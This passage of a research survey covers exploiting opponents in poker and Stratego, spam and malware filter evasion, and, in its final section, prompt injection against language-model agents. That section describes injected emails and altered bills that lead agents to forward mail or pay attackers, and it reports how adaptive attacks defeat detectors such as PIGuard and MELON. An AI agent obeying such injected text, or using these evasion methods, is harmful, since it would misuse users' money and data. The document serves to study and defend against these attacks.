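| 2 | 100% | −2 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 37.5% | | | | |

In round 1, the second player folds to half of all bets, so bluffing does better than passing and the first player switches to bluffing every time. By round 2, the second player has learned to call with queens and kings, and every bluff loses two chips. The totals then give a bluffing rate of 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.625) = 37.5%, already near the equilibrium range. The policy can keep swinging from round to round, as it does when a program learns rock-paper-scissors by repeatedly countering its latest version, but in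 a two-player zero-sum game the average of the policies approaches an equilibrium.

### What an equilibrium leaves on the table

Murgoci and colleagues calculated how much an equilibrium policy and a best response would each earn against several simple opponents in Kuhn poker. The figures are in chips per hand, averaged over both seats.

| Opponent | Habit | Equilibrium earns | Best response earns |
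|---|---|---|---|
| Folder | Never bets and folds to every bet | 0.144 | 1.000 |
| Calling Station | Calls nearly every bet | 0.096 | 0.375 |
| Maniac | Bluffs with every jack | 0 | 0.250 |
| Nit | Bets and calls only with the king | 0 | 0.250 |

Against the Nit, an equilibrium policy gains nothing from an obvious weakness. When the Nit folds queens, the equilibrium player wins more with its bluffs but less with its kings, and the two effects cancel out. A best response bluffs with every jack, while the equilibrium policy bluffs with at most a third of them.

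The equilibrium guarantee is also an average over many hands and both seats. In Kuhn poker, for example, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand even with perfect play. The guarantee applies only to two-player games. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) notes that which policy counts as optimal is still an open question in games with more players.

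### Bets outside the simplified game

Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which every bet has a fixed size, is small enough to solve almost completely. The program Cepheus did this in 2015 with over 900 processor-years of computation, and its policy takes up 11 terabytes. No-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any number of their chips, is far too large to solve this way.

Programs therefore solved a simplified version of the game. They grouped similar hands and played them identically, and they considered only a few bet sizes, such as the size of the pot or all of a player's chips. If an opponent bet some other amount, the program treated it as the most similar size on its list. An opponent can exploit this. To break even, a player has to win a third of the time when calling a pot-sized bet, but 40% of the time when calling a bet of twice the pot. A program that treats the larger bet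 as pot-sized will call with hands that are too weak.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured how much programs could lose in this way. Their exploiter, *local best response*, needs no training. It starts by treating every possible two-card hand for its opponent as equally likely. After each of the opponent's actions, it queries the opponent's program for the probability of that action with each hand, and updates the odds. It then picks its own action by looking one step ahead, assuming that nobody will bet again.

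If there is no bet to match, the estimated value of betting b chips is

f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + b) − (1 − w) × b],

where f is the chance that the opponent folds and w is the chance of winning if it calls. With 10 chips in the pot, a 10-chip bet, a 40% chance of a fold and a 30% chance of winning after a call, the value is 4 + 0.6 × (6 − 7) = 3.4 chips.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed programs of 2016. They also tested a fifth program that treated every hand separately but whose model of betting included only pot-sized and all-in bets. The table gives each program's losses per hand in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). For comparison, a program that always folds loses 750.

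| Program | Exploiter can only fold or call | Exploiter can also bet the pot or all-in | Exploiter has 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Every hand separate | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

In the last two columns, the exploiter only checked or called in the first two of the four betting rounds, because otherwise it bet too much too early. Each of the four competition programs would have lost less than a quarter as much if it had folded every hand.

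Unusual bet sizes caused only part of the damage. The competition programs lost thousands even to bets that were almost always on their lists, so most of their losses came from grouping hands together. Hyperborean 2014 lost no more to 56 bet sizes than to the sizes it had been built for. Results for the fifth program isolate the effect of bet size. A true best response limited to that program's own bet sizes would win only 90 from it, but the local best response won 2,403 with other sizes and 1,849 with just a handful of unfamiliar ones.

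The competition gave almost no sign of these weaknesses. The matches between the top three programs of 2016 were decided by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and Slumbot beat Act1 even though Act1 turned out to be less exploitable. But the local best response could look up each program's odds for every hand, which a person can't do, so a human opponent would probably have won much less.

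### Libratus

In January 2017, the program Libratus beat four top specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* describes the method Libratus used to respond to unusual bets.

The full paper, *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), reports that Libratus stopped grouping hands from the third betting round onwards. It worked out a new policy for the rest of the hand, and again after every further bet by its opponent. It used the exact size of each bet instead of matching it to a similar one on a list. In the paper's tests on smaller games, this made programs much less exploitable than matching did.

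The first half of a poker hand was too large for Libratus to solve during play. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains that Libratus looked up its early moves in a detailed policy calculated in advance, so unusual early bets could still cause trouble. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes the remedy, a self-improvement step that added branches to Libratus's simplified version of the game for moves its opponents had made, and calculated a policy for each.

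The added branches show that the specialists made bets Libratus hadn't prepared for, but not whether the specialists were looking for weaknesses or playing as they normally would. The victory also doesn't show how exploitable Libratus was.

### Restricted responses

Players who leave the equilibrium to exploit an opponent's weakness may be wrong about it, or the opponent may change. Jonathan Little, a professional player, warns that they will lose far more than they could have won if the opponent adjusts quickly and correctly. He recommends sound play with small adjustments until players are fairly sure of an opponent's mistakes.

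*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* introduced a compromise called a restricted Nash response. The player solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow a suspected policy with probability p and can otherwise do anything. When p is 0, the solution is an equilibrium policy, and when p is 1, it is a best response to the suspected policy.

For the earlier rock-heavy player of rock-paper-scissors (50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors), the solution depends on p. If p is below 2/3, the solution remains the equilibrium, because the opponent can use the free part of its strategy to play enough paper and scissors to cancel out the extra rocks. Between 2/3 and 8/9, the solution is to play rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds of the time. Above 8/9, it is to play paper every time.

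| Policy | Gain against the rock-heavy player | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted response (1/3 rock, 2/3 paper) | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Always paper in 2/3 of rounds, equilibrium in the rest | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The restricted response never plays scissors, which would lose to the opponent's frequent rocks, but it still plays rock in case the opponent switches to scissors. Alternating between the equilibrium and always playing paper earns the same but is twice as exploitable.

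The trade-off can be much better in poker. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) calculated restricted responses to a Leduc poker player who calls far too often. With a perfect model of that player and p at 0.5, the response kept 46% of a best response's gain and had only 6% of its exploitability.

### Gifts

A restricted response can still lose to a clever opponent. Ganzfried and Sandholm once conjectured that no player could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, but they disproved this in 2015. In their solution, as Jeary and Turrini describe it, the player risks only what the opponent has already given away.

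A *gift* is a mistake that costs the opponent something even against an equilibrium policy. The player keeps a running allowance, which starts at zero, and does the following in each hand:

1. Work out a best response to the current model of the opponent, and its exploitability.
2. Play it if its exploitability is no more than the allowance. Otherwise, play an equilibrium policy.
3. Look at what the opponent did, and assume that the rest of their policy is as damaging as possible. Add the expected result under that assumption to the allowance, and subtract the value of the game.

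Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker uses the equilibrium policy that bluffs with a third of jacks, and the second player folds a king to a bet. The first player bluffs with a jack against a king in 1/18 of all hands. Folding instead of calling costs the second player three chips each time, so the allowance rises by 3/18, or 0.167. After two such folds it is 0.333. Betting with every card has an exploitability of 0.278, so the first player can now risk it for one hand. If the second player was only pretending to be weak and now responds perfectly, the allowance falls to 0.056 and the first player returns to the equilibrium.

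This version of the method assumes that players see each other's cards after every hand, but in real poker folded cards normally stay hidden. It also can't exploit mistakes that aren't gifts. In rock-paper-scissors, every policy breaks even against the equilibrium, so there are no gifts. The Nit never gives gifts either, although a best response would win a quarter of a chip per hand from it.

A further problem in large games is that programs have only an approximate equilibrium to fall back on. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value of the game with the worst result the program's starting policy could have. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly argues that the usual standard of safety is too strict for policies that are already exploitable.

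### An opponent who fakes a weakness

Li and Huang tested what happens when an opponent sets a trap. Their program counts how often its opponent takes each action in Leduc poker and looks for clear departures from equilibrium. When it finds one, it builds a cautious model of the opponent and calculates restricted responses to it. Before using a response, the program computes the response's exact exploitability over the whole game and rejects it if that exceeds a set limit, here 0.15 chips per hand.

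The trap-setting opponent began with an obvious weakness, waited for the program to start exploiting it, and then switched to a best response. Without the budget, the program lost an average of 1.25 chips per hand, or about 1,000 chips over the 800 hands. With the budget, it lost 0.009 chips per hand, or about seven chips in total.

The budget limits losses even when the model of the opponent is completely wrong, because the program checks its own policy, not the model. But it limits only the loss per hand, so losses can add up over a long match. Ganzfried and Sandholm's allowance prevents this by shrinking as the player loses.

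Caution also reduces the program's winnings. Against 24 opponents with fixed weaknesses, it gained 0.209 chips per hand by the end of the match, compared with 1.169 for a best response. A simpler program switched at random between equilibrium play and a best response to the same model. It gained slightly more, 0.227 chips per hand, but its exploitability reached 2.04.

The program was especially slow to confirm small weaknesses spread over many decisions. It began exploiting one of 12 opponents with such weaknesses within 800 hands, and seven within 5,000. Checking each response by going through the whole game is practical only in games about as small as Leduc poker.

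### AlphaExploitem

AlphaExploitem, from May 2026, learns to recognise weak opponents instead of testing for specific departures from equilibrium. One part of its network processes the current hand, and another processes the actions and revealed cards from earlier hands against the same opponent. Murgoci and colleagues trained it against strong versions of itself, a wider selection of its past versions, and simple scripted players like the Nit and the Maniac.

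They then tested it against the hand-written players from training and against others it had not faced in training. To measure how much it relied on earlier hands, they also tested it with information about those hands hidden. The table shows average winnings per hand, and the last column averages the published best-response figures for each group.

| Game and opponents | Equilibrium | AlphaExploitem, earlier hands hidden | AlphaExploitem | Best response |
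|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, styles from training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new styles | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, styles from training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new styles | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

Hiding the earlier hands cuts the winnings by at least half in every row, so those hands clearly matter. AlphaExploitem also won more than twice as much as equilibrium play did against styles it had never seen. But many of these styles were close to ones from training, such as a slightly less aggressive Maniac, so the distribution shift was fairly mild.

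It is much less clear how safe AlphaExploitem is. Murgoci and colleagues had it play against an equilibrium policy and found that it nearly broke even, which they take as a sign of sound play. But the Nit also breaks even against the Kuhn equilibrium, and it is easy to exploit. A better test would be to train or calculate a best response to AlphaExploitem itself, but they don't report one.

Murgoci and colleagues also did not test AlphaExploitem against an opponent who fakes a weakness. Almost all the opponents in the tests played the same way throughout. The exception, in Kuhn poker, switched between two weak styles every 50 hands, regardless of what AlphaExploitem did. The program can also remember only a limited number of hands. Murgoci and colleagues expect a good range of weak opponents to be harder to write for Texas hold'em.

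### Stratego

Stratego hides much more information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. Google DeepMind's DeepNash applied equilibrium-seeking methods to the game in 2022. Antipov (2026) reports in *Шахматы покорены. Покер покорён. Теперь пал блеф вслепую. ИИ раздавил чемпиона мира* that a newer program, Ataraxos, has since beaten the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, one loss and four draws.

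Ataraxos learns by self-play. During a game, a separate model estimates what the hidden pieces might be, and the program uses these estimates to examine possible continuations before it moves. Antipov reports that Ataraxos outperformed DeepNash with less than a hundredth of the training examples and less than a thirtieth of the self-play games. Training cost a few thousand dollars, while earlier attempts to reach the top level cost millions.

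Visitors to the 2025 world championship played another 40 games against Ataraxos and won two. As with KataGo, strong results against people are weak evidence of how exploitable the program is.

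## Spam and malware filters

Spammers probe email filters much as chess masters once probed engines online. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) reports that spammers opened accounts at large email services such as Hotmail, sent test messages there until they understood how to beat the filter, and then sent the real messages in bulk. Unlike those engines, a filter can learn from the new spam, but only after people have labelled it. Malware detectors, which sort files into harmful and harmless, face the same problem.

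### Scoring one message

Many early filters used naive Bayes, which measures how often each word appears in known spam and in known good mail, then divides the first frequency by the second to get the word's ratio. To calculate the odds that a message is spam, the filter multiplies the ratios of all its words, as if words occurred independently, and then multiplies by the overall ratio of spam to good mail.

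The table scores a message with made-up figures. It assumes half of all mail is spam and ignores the small effect of words missing from the message.

| Word | Share of spam with the word | Share of good mail with the word | Ratio | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 5% | 0.25% | 20 | 20 |
| free | 20% | 2% | 10 | 200 |
| Tuesday | 2% | 6% | 1/3 | 66.7 |
| meeting (added) | 1% | 8% | 1/8 | 8.3 |
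| minutes (added) | 1% | 4% | 1/4 | 2.1 |

Losing a real message is worse than seeing an unwanted one, so filters block mail only when the odds that it is spam are better than even. Suppose a correct decision scores 1, letting spam through scores −1 and blocking a good message scores −10. Blocking then has the higher expected score only if the odds of spam are above (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5. The filter blocks the original three-word message, whose odds are 66.7. When the sender adds two words typical of office mail, the odds fall to 2.1 and the message gets through, even though the filter still rates it about twice as likely to be spam as not. If blocking a good message scored −1,000, the threshold would be 500.5 and the original message would get through unchanged.

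The ratios are a learned shortcut, because "meeting" is a sign of good mail only as long as spammers don't use it. An excerpt from Finn Brunton's history *Spam*, published in Scientific American, describes how spammers filled messages with scrambled literary text to exploit this kind of filter. In 2019, security researchers found a similar shortcut in Cylance's antivirus product, which had learned to trust files that resembled certain harmless software.

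### A filter that expects a disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game with costs on both sides. The filter's payoffs are the ones above, with a penalty of 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a good message. The sender earns 20 for each spam message that gets through but pays for changes. Each added word costs 1 in one version of the game, and each added character costs 0.1 in another. In the third, the sender can only replace words with synonyms, at a cost of 1 each.

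Taking logarithms turns the filter's multiplication into addition, so each change lowers the score by a fixed amount at a fixed price. The sender then solves a shopping problem:

minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to total reduction ≥ score − threshold.

In the example, the score is ln 66.7 = 4.20 and the threshold is ln 5.5 = 1.70, so the sender must lower the score by 2.50. "Meeting" lowers it by 2.08 and "minutes" by 1.39, for a total cost of 2. If every disguise cost more than 20, the sender would leave the message unchanged.

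Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that assumes the sender does this calculation. When a message x′ arrives, the filter works out which spam messages the sender would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ given spam, after disguise) = Σ P(x given spam), over every x that the sender would send as x′.

In the example, only one spam message in 10,000 would naturally contain both "meeting" and "minutes", while about 98% would contain neither. If a sender would add exactly those two words to a spam message, the filter assigns the disguised message the probability of the original, which is almost 10,000 times higher. This raises the odds of spam from 2 to 1 to about 20,000 to 1, so the filter blocks the message.

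Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 good messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The table shows how many of the 481 each filter missed when the penalty for blocking a good message was 10.

| Sender's method | Standard filter | Filter that expects a disguise |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

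When the sender added words, the standard filter missed all the spam. The other filter did about as well as the standard filter did without an opponent. The gain in the filter's payoff was about 0.66 to 0.94 per message, where 1 is perfect.

The new filter also blocked fewer good messages. In most tests it blocked none, while the standard filter blocked one or two. It treats a message that looks like plain spam as less suspicious, because a sensible spammer would have disguised it. But a lazy spammer can exploit this. If the filter follows the formula exactly, it gives a probability of zero to any spam that the sender could easily have disguised but didn't, so the message gets through. The filter is a best response to one kind of sender and is vulnerable to others, just as a player who always plays paper against someone who favours rock is vulnerable to scissors. The error counts don't cover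 spammers who leave such messages undisguised.

The sender in this game also knows every probability the filter uses. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call this assumption unrealistic and study how an attacker could learn enough about a filter without being given those probabilities. They show on real spam data that an attacker can do this efficiently when the filter adds up a score for each word. Their result and the test accounts at Hotmail make the assumption less of a problem than it seems.

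Dalvi and colleagues also let the game run for more than ten rounds, with each side adapting to the other's last move. The filter's payoff never settled, but alternated between two values. When senders add certain innocent words to their spam, those words become common in spam and stop helping. Senders drop them, the words look innocent again, and two rounds later they are back in use. The payoff from using a word depends on how common it is in spam, and the cycle continues because both sides always react to the previous round. The new filter did better than the standard one in every round.

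### Techniques that died out and techniques that persisted

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Pu and Webb looked for this kind of change in real spam from 2003 to 2006. They used SpamAssassin, an open-source filter with hundreds of tests, each for one technique, such as a misspelt drug name. For each month, they calculated the share of spam messages that each test matched, rather than the number, so that changes in the volume of spam would not distort the results.

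Pu and Webb applied 495 tests to an average of 38,889 messages a month, according to *Spam Construction Trends*, in which Irwin and Friedman repeated the study. For 48% of the tests, the spam technique they looked for died out or nearly did. Another 13% tracked techniques that persisted even though the filter could detect them, which Pu and Webb called co-existence. The remaining 39% fluctuated too much to fit either pattern.

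In Irwin and Friedman's own collection of 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007, 51% of techniques died out and 31% persisted. These figures aren't closely comparable with Pu and Webb's. Pu and Webb had not published their exact rules for sorting the techniques, so Irwin and Friedman wrote new ones, and they used a different version of SpamAssassin. Their rules count a technique as extinct if it is missing from the final month. With an average of 3,385 messages a month, a technique that appears in one message in 5,000 would be missing about half the time by chance, so some of the techniques counted as extinct may never have been common.

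In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) tested whether filters caused the changes. They ran six releases of SpamAssassin, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. They then compared how common each technique was before and after SpamAssassin began to detect it. The table gives some of the largest increases and decreases.

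| Technique | Year SpamAssassin added the test | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Sender's address ends in numbers | 2002 | 19% | 6% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer's name suggests a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
| Sender's name mentions drugs | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

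Most techniques became less common after filters began detecting them, but the filters may not have caused all of the decline. Developers write tests for techniques that are already common. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that new kinds of test appeared once a type of spam passed about 10% of the total, and that most filter releases worked best on spam from the year before they came out. If a technique becomes popular and fades for unrelated reasons, developers will often add a test near its peak, and its use will then fall even if the filter has no effect.

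One well-known example also has a timing problem. Spammers used HTML, the code that controls how a message looks, to hide words from filters while keeping them readable to people. Pu and Webb attributed the decline of this technique to better filters, and Calais Guerra and colleagues agreed because SpamAssassin began detecting it in 2004. But the decline had already started at the end of 2003, possibly because of other filters.

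Figures from Hotmail are better evidence that detection matters, because they cover two HTML tricks at the same service over the same period. One replaced ordinary letters with codes. Legitimate mail rarely does this, so it was easy to detect, and its share of spam fell from 5% in 2003 to zero in 2004, soon after Hotmail and others began looking for it. The other trick broke up words with invisible code. Spammers could do this in many ways, some of them hard to detect, and its share rose from 7% to 15%.

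A technique may persist for several reasons after filters can detect it. Some techniques are hard to give up. A spammer can easily stop writing subject lines in capitals, but by the mid-2000s many spammers were renting infected home computers to send their messages, in one case for $3 a month each. These computers are hard to disguise as business mail servers, which probably explains why the home-connection technique became more common after 2004. Pu and Webb suggested that something outside the contest between spammers and filters kept illegal characters in use, although they couldn't say what.

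Another reason is that spam comes from many senders, who adapt at different speeds. In 2010, the 2009 release was the best match for about 60% of spam, the 2007 release for more than 15%, and even older releases for some of the rest. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers used old software or still believed the old tricks worked. Dalvi's game leaves out these slower spammers because it has a single sender who always finds the best disguise.

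### Testing in date order

Splitting an archive at random into training and test data hides any decline in a spam filter's accuracy over time, because the filter trains on mail from the whole period, including mail sent after the test messages. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) describes tests that avoid this problem. The filter receives messages in date order and must classify each one before receiving the correct label. In the basic version, the label arrives immediately, as if from an ideal user. A harder version, added in 2006, delays the labels.

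*TESSERACT* (2019), by Pendlebury and colleagues, re-examined three Android malware detectors using about 129,000 apps from a three-year period. The researchers trained the detectors only on apps older than those in the test data. They took harmful and harmless apps from the same periods, because a detector could otherwise score well by learning to tell old software from new. They also kept the share of malware in the test data realistic. Earlier studies had reported scores of up to 0.99 out of 1, and *TESSERACT* found that mixing dates and using unrealistic shares of malware had commonly inflated such results.

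Date order still doesn't show why a detector gets worse. Ordinary software changes as phones and programming tools change, and ordinary mail changes with the news and the seasons. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, argued that researchers should stop treating spam as a static problem, and listed changes over time as one of its difficulties. The type of error that increases can give a clue to the cause. People who write legitimate mail or software aren't trying to look harmful, so if a fixed filter starts blocking more good items, ordinary change is the more likely cause. An increase in missed spam could come from ordinary change or from spammers adapting to the filter.

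Dalvi and colleagues tried to measure how ordinary change in email affects filters. They trained their filters on the linguistics mailing list and tested them on a separate collection of spam and announcements of jobs and conferences. These filters did only slightly worse than filters trained on that collection. By contrast, an opponent who added words raised the standard filter's misses from 94 to 481. This suggests opponents do far more damage than ordinary change, but the test was easy because the two collections contained fairly similar legitimate mail.

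Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that some of Hotmail's new techniques had worked well on a wide range of old spam, but spammers adapted within a week of their introduction. Old messages don't change in response to a new filter, so testing on them measures how well the filter handles varied spam but not how long it will stay effective. Even an archive in perfect date order has this limitation, because spammers were responding to earlier filters when they wrote the messages in it.

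The same three researchers found that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. But when they tested old and new filters on old and new mail, the age of the mail made no material difference to performance. Spammers might therefore have been rotating through techniques without making spam harder to detect overall, as in Dalvi's repeated game.

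Calais Guerra and colleagues cite a 2004 analysis of about 2,500 messages in which Sullivan concluded that spam evolves slowly. A pattern that stayed constant over time accounted for 70% of the variation, and a changing one for 16%. This finding and the finding that spam changes quickly can both be right, because a small change in wording can get a message past a filter while leaving most of its features the same.

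### Attacks that no real attacker could make

Recent research often measures evasion by making small changes directly to the numbers a classifier receives. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) does this with classifiers for phishing web addresses and network intrusions. It averages each classifier's accuracy over attacks of increasing strength, which change each number by at most 0.3 standard deviations.

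One of their classifiers used XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. Without an attack, it correctly identified 98.1% of phishing and legitimate addresses. An attack called ZOO, which estimates how the classifier responds to tiny changes, lowered average accuracy only to 98.0%. Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, lowered it to 36.2%. XGBoost's output stays constant over small ranges and then jumps, so ZOO's tiny changes usually don't show how to fool it. A developer who tried only ZOO would have concluded that the classifier was almost perfectly robust.

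It is much less clear what the 36.2% means for a real phishing site. Rajhans and Khawarev cite Apruzzese and colleagues, who argue that much research on security classifiers borrows its attacks from computer vision, where small changes to pixels still give a valid image. Network traffic, by contrast, has to follow protocols, and many of its features can take only certain values.

The objection also applies to the phishing test. Each of the classifier's 48 inputs has only two or three possible values, such as 0 for no and 1 for yes. If half the addresses have a feature, a change of 0.3 standard deviations is 0.15, but a yes-or-no feature can't change by 0.15. The attack also altered legitimate addresses to make them look harmful, which a phisher has little reason to do and usually can't. The results show how sensitive the classifier is to its inputs, but they are poor evidence of how often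 a real attacker would get through.

Hotmail's spammers, by contrast, couldn't change the filter's inputs directly and had to send messages that people could read and would respond to, but they could keep trying until something worked. Dalvi's synonym test comes closer to these conditions because the sender has to preserve the message's meaning. The standard filter did best in this version, but it still missed 408 of the 481 spam messages.

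### Retraining and its costs

The usual defence is to retrain the filter on new examples. Microsoft's first learning filter used mail that 20 people had collected and labelled by hand, and the company didn't update it for many months. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message as spam or good. Training a new filter on over a million messages took only about an hour. Most of the effort went into getting fresh, accurate labels faster than spammers could change their methods.

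Developers can also train a classifier on simulated attacks before real ones arrive. Rajhans and Khawarev made a fifth of a neural network's training examples adversarial, which raised its average accuracy under attack by about 8 to 12 percentage points but lowered its accuracy without an attack by 2% to 4%. That loss would be serious for a mail service that handles millions of good messages a day if even a small part of it came from marking those messages as spam.

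Updates can also discard defences that are still useful. SpamAssassin's 2009 release added 92 tests and removed 253 from the previous one. It was a big improvement overall, but the kind of spam that the 2007 release detected best became more common again in 2010. Calais Guerra and colleagues suspect that spammers had noticed the gap and gone back to an old tactic. The researchers propose combining old and new filters, much as AlphaStar's main agents kept playing against past opponents.

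A more basic problem with retraining is that the attacker writes part of the new training data. In the earlier example, "meeting" appeared in 1% of spam and 8% of good mail. Suppose spammers start putting it in 20% of their messages, and the filter retrains with every label correct. The word's ratio rises from 1/8 to 20/8, or 2.5. A colleague's note containing "free" and "meeting" used to have spam odds of 10 × 1/8 = 1.25 and got through. Its odds are now 10 × 2.5 = 25, and the filter blocks it. Spammers can no longer use "meeting" to get past the filter, but they have made the filter less useful to the people it protects.

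False labels would do even more damage. Dalvi and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the filter's original training data, which is harder to guarantee when the labels come from the public. Spammers had Hotmail accounts too, so some could have been among the volunteers who labelled mail. A few false labels among 100,000 a day would have had little effect, but a small organisation that trains its filter on a few users' reports is more vulnerable.

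Defenders can avoid some of these problems by relying on features that are hard for senders to change. In Dalvi's game, the sender gives up when a disguise costs more than a delivered message is worth. Many email services block internet addresses known to send spam, because a sender can't hide its address as easily as it can change a message's words. However, services typically updated their lists once an hour, and some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before the next update, then moved to another.

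## Prompt injection and the defences of language-model agents

In a language-model *agent*, a language model carries out a user's request by calling *tools*, such as functions that send emails, make payments or open files. To do this it usually has to read text by strangers, including web pages, reviews and incoming mail. In a *prompt injection*, a stranger writes text that the agent treats as an instruction. A user might ask for a summary of the day's mail, and one of the emails might make the agent forward everything to a third party. Fooling an agent can do more harm than getting a message past a spam filter into an inbox, because the agent acts on what it reads and can move money.

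Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, attributes prompt injection to how language models take their input. The user's request and text from untrusted sources reach the model in a single stream, and nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow the user's instructions while treating the other text only as information.

### What a detector learns

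Many defences put a detector between the agent and the text it reads. The detector is usually a small language model trained on ordinary text and known injections, and it removes whatever it classes as an injection. Known injections share a style as well as a purpose, and many address the assistant directly and give it orders. A detector can score well by recognising this style, a learned shortcut much like the reliance on word frequencies in early spam filters. An attacker can reword an injection to look like ordinary content, so that it no longer resembles the injections the detector trained on.

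*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) describes an attack on a banking agent protected by a detector called PIGuard. A user asked the agent to pay a bill, which an attacker had altered to redirect the money. PIGuard deleted most of the added text when it was written as a message to the assistant, and the attack failed. But when the text looked like part of the bill, PIGuard let it all through and the agent paid the attacker. This second version contained nothing that read as an instruction, so PIGuard would have needed information about whom the user really owed to catch it.

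### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with *adaptive attacks*, which an attacker designs or retrains against the specific defence in place. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

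Three of the defences change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the stranger's text. Another three train the model on attacks. The reported attack success rate against one of these, MetaSecAlign, was 2%, but the adaptive attack reached 96%. Four are detectors. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, use a hidden check. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call again, MELON flags the stranger's text as the cause.

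The table covers the defences that Nasr and colleagues added to two ordinary models. They used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, chat, travel and banking tasks in simulated accounts. The fixed attack comes with the benchmark. The last column gives the share of all AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
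|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks off the text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Repeating the request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
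| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any defence tested only with that attack and that model would have received a perfect score. PIGuard resisted the adaptive attack best on Gemini, but it removed so much harmless text that the agent completed about half as many tasks.

These rates show that someone can break the defences, which is what Nasr and colleagues set out to test. They are less useful for predicting what an ordinary attacker would achieve, because the automated attacker could make up to 800 attempts per case and saw the agent's output and the detectors' confidence scores.

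### The human testers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the automated attack tried, while the automated attack succeeded in 69% of them.

The comparison somewhat favours the human participants, because hundreds of them could try each case while the automated attack had a single run. Only three participants tried all 29 cases. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the automated attack.

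The share of individual entries that succeeded was much lower, and defences didn't always reduce it. With MELON, it fell from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. With PromptGuard, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. PromptGuard probably didn't make the agent more vulnerable, since the mix of experts, beginners and people resubmitting the same entry could differ with and without the defence.

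### AutoDojo

Human testing is expensive and hard to repeat. AutoDojo automates testing by building new attacks for each combination of agent and defence. Its attacker knows much less than Nasr's and sees only how often each attempt succeeds. Ma and colleagues used it on ten defences and five models, with 57 tasks from AgentDojo and 21 attacker goals combined into 389 cases. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini.

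| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attack succeeds | AutoDojo succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
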